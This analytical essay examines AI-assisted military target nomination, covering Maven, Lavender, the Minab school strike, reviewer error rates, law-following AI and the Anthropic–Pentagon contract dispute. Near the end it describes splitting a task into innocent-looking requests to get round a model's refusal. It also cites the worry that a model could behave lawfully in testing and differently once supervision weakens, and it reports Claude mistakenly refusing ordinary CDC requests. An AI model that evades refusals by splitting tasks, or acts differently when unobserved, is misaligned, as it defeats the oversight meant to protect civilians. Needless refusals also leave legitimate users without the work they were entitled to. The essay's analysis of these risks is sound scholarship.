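AI's role in the strike is still unclear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's count of 157 dead and a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision. If he and Bloomberg are both right, a human approved a machine's wrong recommendation. If Bloomberg is wrong, the case shows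 that reviewers with an outdated file will approve a bad target whether or not AI proposed it.

Additional reviewers catch fewer errors when they all rely on the same summary. If three people each independently catch 30% of 100 errors, about 34 remain (100 × 0.7³). If all three read the same misleading summary, the second and third may catch nothing that the first missed, leaving 70. On these assumptions, review by the IDF's analyst, approving officer and commander could leave anywhere from 34 to 70 errors, depending on whether the officer and commander see the evidence or only the analyst's conclusion.

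The order in which a reviewer sees information may also matter. Participants in the aircraft experiments committed to an answer before they heard the advice. An officer reviewing nominations normally sees the program's answer first, so he never forms his own opinion independently. Hiding the program's score until he has recorded his judgment would let him do so, but he would still know that the program had chosen every file on his desk. A unit could therefore mix in files on people the program did not nominate. If the officer calls half of those people fighters too, his agreement with the program is very weak evidence that its nominations are correct.

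Supervisors can measure what share of errors a reviewer catches by planting some. They add to the queue files of people whom earlier investigations cleared, preferably people like Adem who look suspicious at first. The planted files must carry a hidden mark that stops them from reaching a strike cell. If an officer catches 15 of 50, his catch rate is about 30%, with a 95% range of roughly 17% to 43%. At the same catch rate, 500 planted files across a unit would narrow the range to 26% to 34%. Planting also makes errors less rare, which may help reviewers stay alert. The method requires records of people whom analysts rejected, which Israel reportedly had not kept by 2021.

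Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best defences against automation bias make people examine an output critically and verify it independently. Explanations from the software are less reliable. If they are too simple or too hard to follow, they can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Human review is only useful if the reviewer can refuse a nomination. An officer may have the formal right to reject a file but be under strong pressure not to, because his superiors want more targets. If he must also give a reason to reject a nomination but none to approve it, the process in effect presumes that the person is a target, which is the reverse of what Article 50(1) requires in a case of doubt. The same happens if files go forward when nobody has had time to open them.

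A refusal also has to be recorded, or the program may nominate Adem again. If it nominates him twice more and each new reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting the mistake, there is a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) that at least one of them approves the nomination.

### The September 2026 hearing and the case for procedure

At a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing in Congress on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times). The five witnesses at the hearing came from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026),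 listed the "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" among the growing concerns.

Citing similar concerns, Human Rights Watch urges states in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026) to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until rules and guarantees are in place. Just Security warns that, besides automation bias, analysts who spend their days confirming a system's choices may lose the skill to make their own. A review that works in its first year could therefore weaken later without any change in the rules.

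Defenders of current practice reply that review works when people follow the procedure. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, an Oregon television station. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that critics are wrong to assume that little or no review takes place. It says that the software sorts and ranks, but its recommendations must still meet rigid criteria, and that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and a commander decides.

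In a similar but less comfortable reply, Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, but lacks the institutional commitment to do so. On this view, the Minab strike is evidence that the people who ran the procedure failed, not that the procedure was flawed.

This argument has considerable merit. Comparing the Minab record with recent images required no new technology, and an IDF analyst who properly investigated every name would find many of Lavender's mistakes. Hegseth's version is the weakest, because a human can make the decisions without reviewing them carefully, as B. did when, by his own account, he made one every 20 seconds.

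Human review is weakest where the procedure permits a check that can't find the error. An American commander can act on an honest analyst's reading of an old file, and an Israeli analyst can check a suggestion using only the sources behind it. Both may have followed every step. Procedures also assume a certain amount of time for review, and analysts run out of it when software multiplies the nominations but the number of analysts stays the same. A force that says its review works could settle much of the argument by planting wrong nominations in a test, then reporting what share its officers caught and how much time they had for each file. No armed force is publicly known to have reported either figure.

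## Checking nominations against what happened afterwards

Planted files can measure how well officers catch mistakes that their supervisors already know about. After a force acts against people who were really nominated, it has to find out who they were to learn how many of those nominations were mistakes. It then has to put the findings where analysts and developers will use them.

### What a force records about the people it kills

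Under US doctrine, staff assess a strike by its physical damage, by whether the target can still function, and by the effect on the wider enemy system. After a strike on Adem's shop, they would study the drone video and perhaps listen for calls mourning him. If the fighters' phones kept working, staff might conclude that the group had found another technician. They would not learn from any of this that Adem had never worked for the group.

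Investigators determine whether a victim was a civilian in a separate inquiry, which often starts only when someone reports civilian deaths. The US military's findings use the phrase "more likely than not", as in a 2024 report on a strike in Iraq quoted in Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. That standard can hide a lot of doubt. Suppose a strike kills ten men, each with a 40% chance of having been a civilian. On average, four of them would be civilians, but an assessor who applied the standard to each man separately would record none. Before the strike, the same doubt would have counted in the men's favour under Article 50(1).

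The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. In 2013 the White House denied treating every military-age man near a target as a combatant.

A wrong label can also go uncorrected for a long time. On 1 April 2018 an American air strike hit a vehicle near El Buur in central Somalia, and US Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. The Intercept (2019) reported that the dead included a woman and a child, and the command took a year to admit it. At least two of the five labels were wrong. Yet the Pentagon's own investigation found that the forces had followed standard operating procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). No public evidence connects this strike with AI.

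Outside counts are much higher than official ones. In early 2020, according to The Intercept (2020), Africa Command still said that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had caused only those two civilian casualties. Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, put civilian deaths at up to 6,800% more, or about 138. Amnesty International interviewed 142 survivors and found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in just five strikes, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. Outsiders can also be wrong, since much of what they know comes from local reports in a country at war. But the command probably missed most civilian casualties if it found only two in hundreds of attacks. In 2025 it stopped releasing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), so outsiders now have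 even less to compare.

Detention can produce better evidence, because Adem could explain about the phones and an investigator could visit the shop. But the evidence is worse if officials count the detention itself as proof. For example, treating the Xinjiang detentions as confirmed cases would give the police platform a precision of 67%, whether or not any detainee had planned violence.

Outcomes also reveal very little about the people a program does not nominate. In the first example from Adem's town, the program did not nominate 950 people, 5 of whom were fighters. The force might learn of one of the five when he attacked a patrol. It would have no reason to check the 945 who were not fighters, so its records would be almost entirely about people who had already aroused suspicion.

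### How wrong labels return to the program

If developers train a classifier on records of the dead, mistakes in those records can change whom it nominates next. Suppose 100 men in Adem's region have phone records like his, with many short calls from fighters' phones. Ten of them are fighters, and five of those are already on the intelligence service's list of known members. A classifier trained to recognise people on the list gives each man a score of 0.05, since 5 of the 100 are on it.

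Commanders want more targets, so they lower the threshold, and the force kills 20 of the other 95 men. Only five of the 95 were fighters, so on average about one of the 20 was. The developers then retrain the classifier, with one of two sets of records:

| | Every man killed recorded as a fighter | True status recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations recorded as correct | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Men from the group on the training list | 25 | 6 |
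| New score for a phone record like Adem's | 0.25 | 0.06 |

With the first set, the score is five times what it was, though nobody has learned anything new about the group. If a commander became more cautious and raised the threshold to 0.20, he would still receive the names of the 75 remaining men, only 4 of whom are fighters. He would also have a reason to trust those names because, according to the force's records, the last 20 were all correct.

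Accurate records would have provided 19 of the negative examples a classifier most needs, but the first way of counting wrongly labels them as positive.

Wrong labels can spread even without retraining. When an analyst enters Adem in the database as a dead fighter, each of his 400 contacts gains a link to a fighter. A program that counts such links will raise all their scores, including those of his mother and the shop's suppliers.

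No armed force has publicly described training its nomination software on strike records, so it is unknown whether this loop has occurred. Unit 8200 reportedly made 150 updates in 11 days, so a system can change fast enough for a loop to begin within a single operation.

### Israel's database of named fighters

A list of dead fighters by name is a stricter record than a body count. In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the *Guardian* reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. At that time, Gaza's health authorities put the total number of Palestinians killed at about 53,000. The named fighters made up 17% of that total, so the news organisations concluded that about 83% of the dead were civilians. The Israeli military told the *Guardian* that the figures were incorrect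 but did not specify which ones.

The 83% counts as civilians any fighters whom the military killed but did not identify. If there were 5,000 of them (an invented number), the civilian share would be 74%. Civilians wrongly listed as fighters in the database would instead make the 83% too low. One intelligence source told the reporters that people were promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death, which suggests that counts from units in the field were looser than the named list.

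The database can't be used to calculate Lavender's precision. That would require a list of the people whom Lavender marked and the army killed, with evidence of each person's role that did not come from Lavender. If an analyst listed a man as a fighter because Lavender had given him a high score, his entry in the database would only repeat the nomination.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct attempt to compare outcomes with and without targeting software concerns Somalia. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, compared the two years before Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the deaths per 100 strikes follow:

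| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

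The increase in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), is weak evidence that the underlying risk rose. If the risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in four.

Policy also changed at nearly the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The Obama administration had already widened the grounds for strikes in 2016, according to The War Horse, a military news site, so the rules also changed during the period before Maven.

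The War Horse also cites an Airwars count of 19 strikes in 2016. If Airwars counted strikes the same way for both publications, most of the 64 earlier strikes took place in 2017, and the escalation had begun before the software arrived.

Troops did not necessarily use Maven once it arrived. In Manson's account, special operators disconnected it after the first field trial. A before-and-after comparison would count strikes from that period as "after", though they can hardly be attributed to Maven. The Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot separate those that did from the others.

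Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. Its minimum is lower than the 104 deaths that the new analysis counts in four years, even though it covers almost 19 years. The new analysis covers all alleged US strikes, so it probably includes incidents that the archived total leaves out. Much of the information from before 2019 also came from another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, and a change in who collects reports can change the number of deaths recorded.

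Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that introducing Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven increased harm. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed, and the figures could have been the same if the software had made no difference.

Somalia was also a poor place to learn from mistakes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026, Airwars version) quotes Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, calling Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts. The US military was trying out new software in a country where, by its own count, there had been two or fewer civilian casualties.

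### Barisha and the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Individual strikes can show where in the process an error arose. In 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, a farm labourer named Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends, some 300 metres away. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm.

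The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

This would count as a success in a test of Maven's detection accuracy, because there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was treating the men inside as a threat, which detecting a vehicle can't establish. But the van would probably have driven on if nobody had noticed it. Better sensors can therefore endanger civilians if the force becomes faster at finding people than at working out who they are.

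In the second case, the US military accepts that it killed a civilian but cannot establish whether AI was involved. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack had killed three people at an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. Airwars identified him in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) and obtained the military's letter of condolence to his brother.

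That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, had told Bloomberg that computer vision helped identify the targets. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi, a spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting, then added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

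The first answer is weak evidence that AI played no part. Airwars has read hundreds of the US military's civilian harm assessments and found that none examined the technology behind the choice of target, so they would not have found signs of AI even if it had been used.

Even with a complete log, al-Rawi's death might not count as a nomination error. His family's account suggests that the car was the target and he was a bystander. Maven could have identified the car correctly, and the strike could still have killed him because nobody saw him or because the weapon was too powerful for the street. The official record of the victims also changed, but seventeen months after the strike the record still contained nothing a developer could learn from. According to Newswav, the military's report in late 2024 found two civilian deaths more likely than not, while a report in July 2025 confirmed the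 death of one man.

### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows what can happen when a correction does not reach the target record. A satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings at the site. An analyst wrote a correction in 2019, but it never reached the main intelligence database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard seven years later.

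Officials did not at first blame AI. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described a preliminary finding of an American "targeting error". In the same month, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and attributed it to human error in wartime, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

Bloomberg's later investigation, which cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, attributed a larger role in the strike to the software. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, and its sources said that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in the system's recommendations. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) adds, from the same investigation, that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent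 intelligence. Erfan's headline goes too far, because the review is unpublished and its reported findings also include old records and staff cuts.

Staff cuts had removed people who might have noticed the playground. Bloomberg reported that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school before the strike.

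Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes suggest that a check for stale records was feasible, but they do not establish that the lack of one caused the strike.

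Since the database itself was wrong, Maven may have contributed indirectly, by cutting the work on target lists from hours to minutes and leading staff to believe that the software had checked the records. To decide how much this mattered, investigators would have to establish whether anyone would have compared the record with a recent image if the process had been slower. There is reason to doubt it, because the error had already survived years of slower work.

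A UN fact-finding mission issued the most recent published finding by an official body. It reported that 123 of the dead were children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of attacking a civilian object. The Pentagon's own inquiry has taken longer. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report of delays in July, and Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections.

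### Testing the claim that the software protects civilians

Supporters of these systems argue that such cases give a one-sided picture. Bot Mutiny reports that a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Israeli military has said that the Gospel reduced civilian casualties. They could plausibly be right, because a shared no-strike list prevents attacks based on an old spreadsheet, and software can watch for people walking into a blast area while the crew concentrates on the target. Deaths that the software prevents also leave no evidence for Airwars to investigate.

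But neither organisation has published a comparison that supports the claim, and a fair comparison has to separate harm per strike from total harm. In Somalia, strikes rose from 64 to 153, so the software would have had to cut civilian deaths per strike by 58% to keep civilian deaths at 25. With a smaller cut, fewer civilians would have died per strike but more would have died overall. That smaller cut would still have saved lives if the extra strikes would have happened anyway, but not if they happened only because the software found more targets.

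The effect of changes in the rules is harder to separate from the effect of the software. One method is to find a similar conflict where the rules changed in the same way but forces didn't have Maven, then subtract the change in deaths per 100 strikes there from the change in Somalia. Deaths per 100 strikes rose by 13 in Somalia. If they had risen by 16 in the other conflict, Maven would appear to have prevented 3 deaths per 100 strikes, but if they had risen by only 3, it would appear to have added 10. Iraq and Syria can't serve as the comparison because Maven arrived there in the same month.

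A military could run a better-controlled test by giving new software to some targeting teams, chosen at random, before others. All teams would work in the same theatre, under the same rules and on the same kinds of target. Investigators who did not know which team had chosen each target would then establish who had died, using witnesses on the ground as well as video. They would report the share of people attacked who were lawful targets, the civilians killed per strike and the total killed each month.

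Such a test needs many strikes, because a few can dominate the averages. The Pentagon has accepted that it killed more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). That is more than the Somalia analysis's minimum count for four years. The share of strikes that harm any civilian is a steadier measure, but investigators would need about 600 strikes in each group to reliably detect a change from 14% to 20%. The campaign against Iran, with 13,000 targets in 38 days, far exceeded that number. Central Command would also have to record which strikes used AI, and in al-Rawi's case it could not tell whether AI had been used.

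## Whose intent the system should carry out

A complete record of who died in a campaign can show whether the nominations were right only if someone has decided what the system was supposed to find. The analyst who types a request, the commander who gives the order and the government that sets the policy all have a say in that, and the law limits what all three may ask for.

### Request, order, policy and law

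In Adem's town, the four sources of intent might look like this:

| Source of intent | Whom it covers | Adem, the repairman |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's request | Everyone in regular contact with known fighters | Included |
| Commander's order | Members who run the group's communications | Excluded |
| State policy | The armed wing's senior members and specialists | Excluded |
| Law | Members of the armed group, and civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities | Excluded |

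The commander's order concerned a job, but the database contains only contacts, so the analyst entered the closest query the software could handle. He hasn't disobeyed anyone, but if the program returns Adem's name, it has followed his query without doing what the commander wanted.

Unlike the other three, the law never requires an army to attack a fighter, even one it may lawfully attack, so a program can't take its goal from the law alone. Policy is often narrower than the law. Before October 2023, according to Abraham's sources, Israel reserved the term "human target" for senior operatives. A program that nominated every junior fighter then could have stayed within the law and still gone beyond what the state wanted.

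A nomination should therefore satisfy all four. A commander may order strikes on fewer people than the policy allows but can't add people whom the law protects. The IDF's written procedure follows this order of priority, since it binds every intelligence officer and requires every proposed target to meet the legal definition. But a state first has to choose between the ICRC's membership test and the broader one.

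### Instructions followed, missed and refused

When operators ask a program to name people to attack, their instruction may be lawful or unlawful, and the program may or may not do what they asked.

| | Lawful: "find current fighters" | Unlawful: "find everyone on the group's payroll" |
|---|---|---|
| The program does what they asked | It nominates a fighter | It nominates a civil defence worker |
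| The program does something else | It nominates the fighter's brother, who shares his phone | It returns no names and gives the reason |

The brother and the civil defence worker are in equal danger, but the program failed in the brother's case and worked as instructed in the civil defence worker's. Better data could save the brother but would not help the civil defence worker, and a more accurate program would find more of his colleagues.

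Suppose the group governs the town and pays 20 fighters and 60 civilian employees. A program told to find everyone on the payroll detects 90% of them and nominates nobody else, so its list has 18 fighters and 54 civilians. Developers who test it against the instruction will measure a precision of 100%, although its precision is only 25% when measured against the law. If they improve it until it finds everybody on the payroll, the list gains 2 fighters and 6 civilians.

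The reported broadening of Lavender's definition of "Hamas operative" was a problem of this kind. When police officers and civil defence workers appeared on the list, the software was applying the definition its operators had chosen. B., the senior officer, told Abraham that it would be "a shame to waste bombs" on such people because they did not really endanger soldiers. His objection was to the waste, but the law protects rescue workers regardless of what a bomb costs.

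Another of Abraham's sources called the boundary of Hamas membership vague. He asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary counts as an operative, and whether someone who has left does. Under the law, someone who has left is a civilian again, and there is at least a test for the unpaid helper. Developers can't train a classifier without some answer to these questions. If nobody gives them the legal answer, whoever compiles the training list decides who counts as an operative, perhaps without realizing it.

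### When targets become the output

Pressure from superiors can change what analysts look for even when their orders are lawful. B. told Abraham that his superiors constantly demanded, "Bring us more targets." In his book, the commander of Unit 8200 also treats quantity as the problem to solve, complaining that however many people an army assigns to the work, "you still cannot produce enough targets per day."

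An analyst whose superiors count targets can raise the count by investigating more people, accepting lower scores from the software, or widening the category of people who qualify. Investigation takes hours for each name, while lowering the score threshold or widening the category takes a few minutes for the whole list. The analyst can therefore drift from asking the software "who is fighting?" to asking "who else could we list?" without anybody giving an unlawful order.

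Counting only correct names would not remove the incentive. The earlier lists for Adem's town contained either 12 names, 9 of them fighters, or 50 names, 15 of them fighters. The longer list wins on total names (50 to 12) and also on fighters found (15 to 9). The result can change only if wrong names count against the unit. Let each wrong name cancel *k* correct ones:

longer list: 15 − 35*k*  shorter list: 9 − 3*k*

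The shorter list scores higher once *k* exceeds 6/32, or about 0.19. Anyone who prefers the longer list for attack is therefore treating a wrong name as less than a fifth as important as a correct one. A unit that never counts its wrong names is in effect setting *k* to zero.

The officers said that after the army approved Lavender's lists, their superiors in effect asked them to treat the system's output "as an order" when it labelled a man a militant. The IDF rejects their account of Lavender and says it is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

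The IDF's statement does not discuss how the IDF measures analysts' work, so it leaves the testimony about pressure largely unanswered. Superiors can shout for more targets even under a rule that every target must meet the legal definition. A former chief of staff publicly praised the figure of 100 new targets a day, which gives the anonymous officers' testimony some outside support. Armies need targets in a war and can properly count them, but the counting does harm when they don't also count mistakes.

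### Leaving the law to people

One view of alignment is that software should do what its operators ask, and that commanders, lawyers and courts should enforce the law. A court martial can punish an officer but not a program. Legal judgments also depend on information a program may not have, such as what a strike is meant to achieve. If software overrode a lawful order by mistake, soldiers could die because of a judgment that nobody in the chain of command had made.

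The analysts who select targets help enforce the law because they can object to unlawful orders. If a commander told 100 analysts to compile a list of rescue workers to bomb, some would ask questions, refuse, or report him. A program can produce the same list for one compliant officer. Replacing the analysts with a program removes most of the people who might have objected, even if the law stays the same.

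Defenders can reasonably reply that the remaining reviewers are enough if those reviewers examine the evidence. This defense is weak for the 20-second checks that B. described, which could not reveal an unlawful category.

### Building refusals into the software

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an alternative in the late 2000s, an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. The governor is a separate module between the software that proposes a lethal action and the hardware that carries it out. It compares each proposal with written constraints taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the action if any constraint forbids it or if none requires it. If the action passes, the module estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon or firing position that would keep that harm within limits.

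Arkin argued that a machine of this kind might behave better than soldiers, because it would not act from fear or revenge. B. defended Lavender in similar terms, telling Abraham that "the machine did it coldly" and that this made it easier. But such a machine also does not hesitate over a list of policemen, and a soldier's unease is sometimes the last safeguard for the people on that list.

A nomination system could use a similar module between the scores and the list, with a rule that no name goes forward without evidence of a combat role. That rule would stop a request for everyone on the payroll. It probably wouldn't help Adem, because the module has to take its facts from his file, which wrongly describes him as a communications technician.

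Arkin's constraints had to be written in a form that a computer could apply, but language models can read the law itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) starts from this ability. It deals with AI agents, defined as systems that perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. Such agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them. The paper proposes designing agents that stay within the law when serving the people who direct them, and that refuse illegal tasks.

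An earlier forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines a law-following AI as one that obeys a chosen set of laws as if they applied to it as they do to a human, whether or not the person directing it wants it to. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a stricter requirement for governments, that officials verify that agents will obey the law even when instructed not to before giving them government power. Under this proposal, an agent asked to nominate every man of fighting age in Adem's town would decline, as a conscientious analyst should.

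A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1* objected that few laws are worth building in, because a system that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously a good idea. The reply was that the proposal had only ever covered a defined set of laws. Target nomination supports the reply. Almost everyone supports the general rule against attacking civilians, but an officer under pressure to produce targets may prefer to overlook it in a particular case, and a system that follows his preferences would overlook it too.

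Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could assign duties to AI agents without making them legal persons, but doubts that developers can make compliance last, because a model might behave lawfully during testing and differently once supervision weakens. The WARBENCH tests point to the simpler problem that a model can't refuse a request it doesn't recognise as unlawful.

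Operators can also get round a system's refusal, on purpose or not, by splitting a task into separate requests. One request might be for the municipal payroll, another for the home addresses of the people on it, and a third for their movements at night. Each has innocent uses, and only someone who sees all three and knows that a strike cell will receive the result can recognise the purpose. Armed forces have good reasons to keep information secret between units, but this secrecy makes the purpose harder to recognise.

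Mistaken refusals also cause problems. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's requests. Its maker, Anthropic, had to help fix this. In a war, a mistaken refusal could leave a real fighter off the target list.

The proposal is still developing, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call law-following agents only "plausibly desirable". In target nomination, refusals look most useful against requests that are illegal on any reading of the law, such as those based on age and sex or on a civilian salary. They help much less when the request is lawful but the facts are wrong. A classifier like the one described in the Lavender reports only produces scores, so another program would have to do the refusing.

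### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that people can lack control of a system even when one of them presses the final button. They set two conditions for control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

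One practical test of tracking is to ask which facts would have to change for the nomination to change. If an analyst adds a note that Adem repairs phones for the whole town and his name stays on the list, the process isn't responding to a fact that should decide the matter. The sex check that Abraham's sources described responds only to whether the target is a man, so the process did not meet the tracking condition, even with a human present at that step.

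Tracing gives a less obvious result for Lavender. B. is a poor candidate for the person responsible, because he approved targets without having to learn why the program had chosen them. The data scientists knew how loosely the team had applied the term "Hamas operative", but they did not order strikes. The best candidate is whoever authorised officers to adopt the lists in full after a check found that about 10% of the names were wrong. If the testimony is right, that person knew the error rate and accepted it. In that case, the use of software left no gap in responsibility, though outsiders don't know who the person is.

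Critics can ask whose reasons the system should track. If a commander wanted ever more names, a program that kept finding them would be responding perfectly to his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that they mean morally relevant reasons, not whatever an operator wants. But then somebody has to specify which reasons count, and the order of priority among request, policy and law has to come from elsewhere. Tracing can also become a formality if an army names a responsible officer who has no power to change the system. The two conditions are more useful for finding where people lost control of a process than for deciding what an officer should do with a file.

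### Whether machines should nominate people at all

Some critics would stop machines from nominating people for attack. Human Rights Watch wants a halt until rules are in place, and a permanent ban would go further. The argument for a permanent ban is that software can only infer whether someone belongs to an armed group, and that scoring a whole population casts suspicion on people whom the law presumes to be civilians.

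The main objection is that an army still has to find the enemy's fighters, and without good lists of them it may bomb whole districts instead. Supporters can reply that slowing nomination is part of the purpose, because an army that must build each case by hand will attack fewer people in their homes. But they can't guarantee that it will attack fewer people overall.

Defining what to ban is also difficult, because general-purpose software can nominate people. A spreadsheet can do it by ranking people by their number of calls to known fighters, and a language model can do it by answering a question about who maintains an armed group's phones. A ban could instead prohibit attacks on anyone whom software first brought to attention. Inspectors could then check whether each target file began with a human source. Enforcement would still depend on how states describe their own tools, and Israel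 already describes Lavender as a database.

The argument for a ban is strongest where software scores an entire population to find low-ranking members of an armed group to bomb. Each strike gains little, training data are scarcest, and a mistake kills a civilian and perhaps his family. The argument is much weaker where software chooses whom to watch, because an error does less harm and the intelligence service can correct it. In an intermediate case, software could look for evidence about a man whom other intelligence has already identified, including evidence that clears him.

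### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "any lawful use"

Companies that supply language models can also influence what the models do, through training and contracts. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested how much of that influence a supplier may keep.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the facts. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.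 On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for companies whose products might expose the military to sabotage or spying, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The company refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

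Anthropic gave both technical and moral reasons for the limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and the company feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. He presented the limits as based on knowledge of how the models fail. The company also said that removing them would contradict its "deeply held values". Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

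The government argued that the department, "not a private company", must decide what its AI tools can safely do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. The argument is serious because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and commanders need to know that a tool will work when they have a lawful use for it.

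"Veto" overstates Anthropic's power, however, because its limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The government version recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, so it might never have found out if an analyst had broken the policy.

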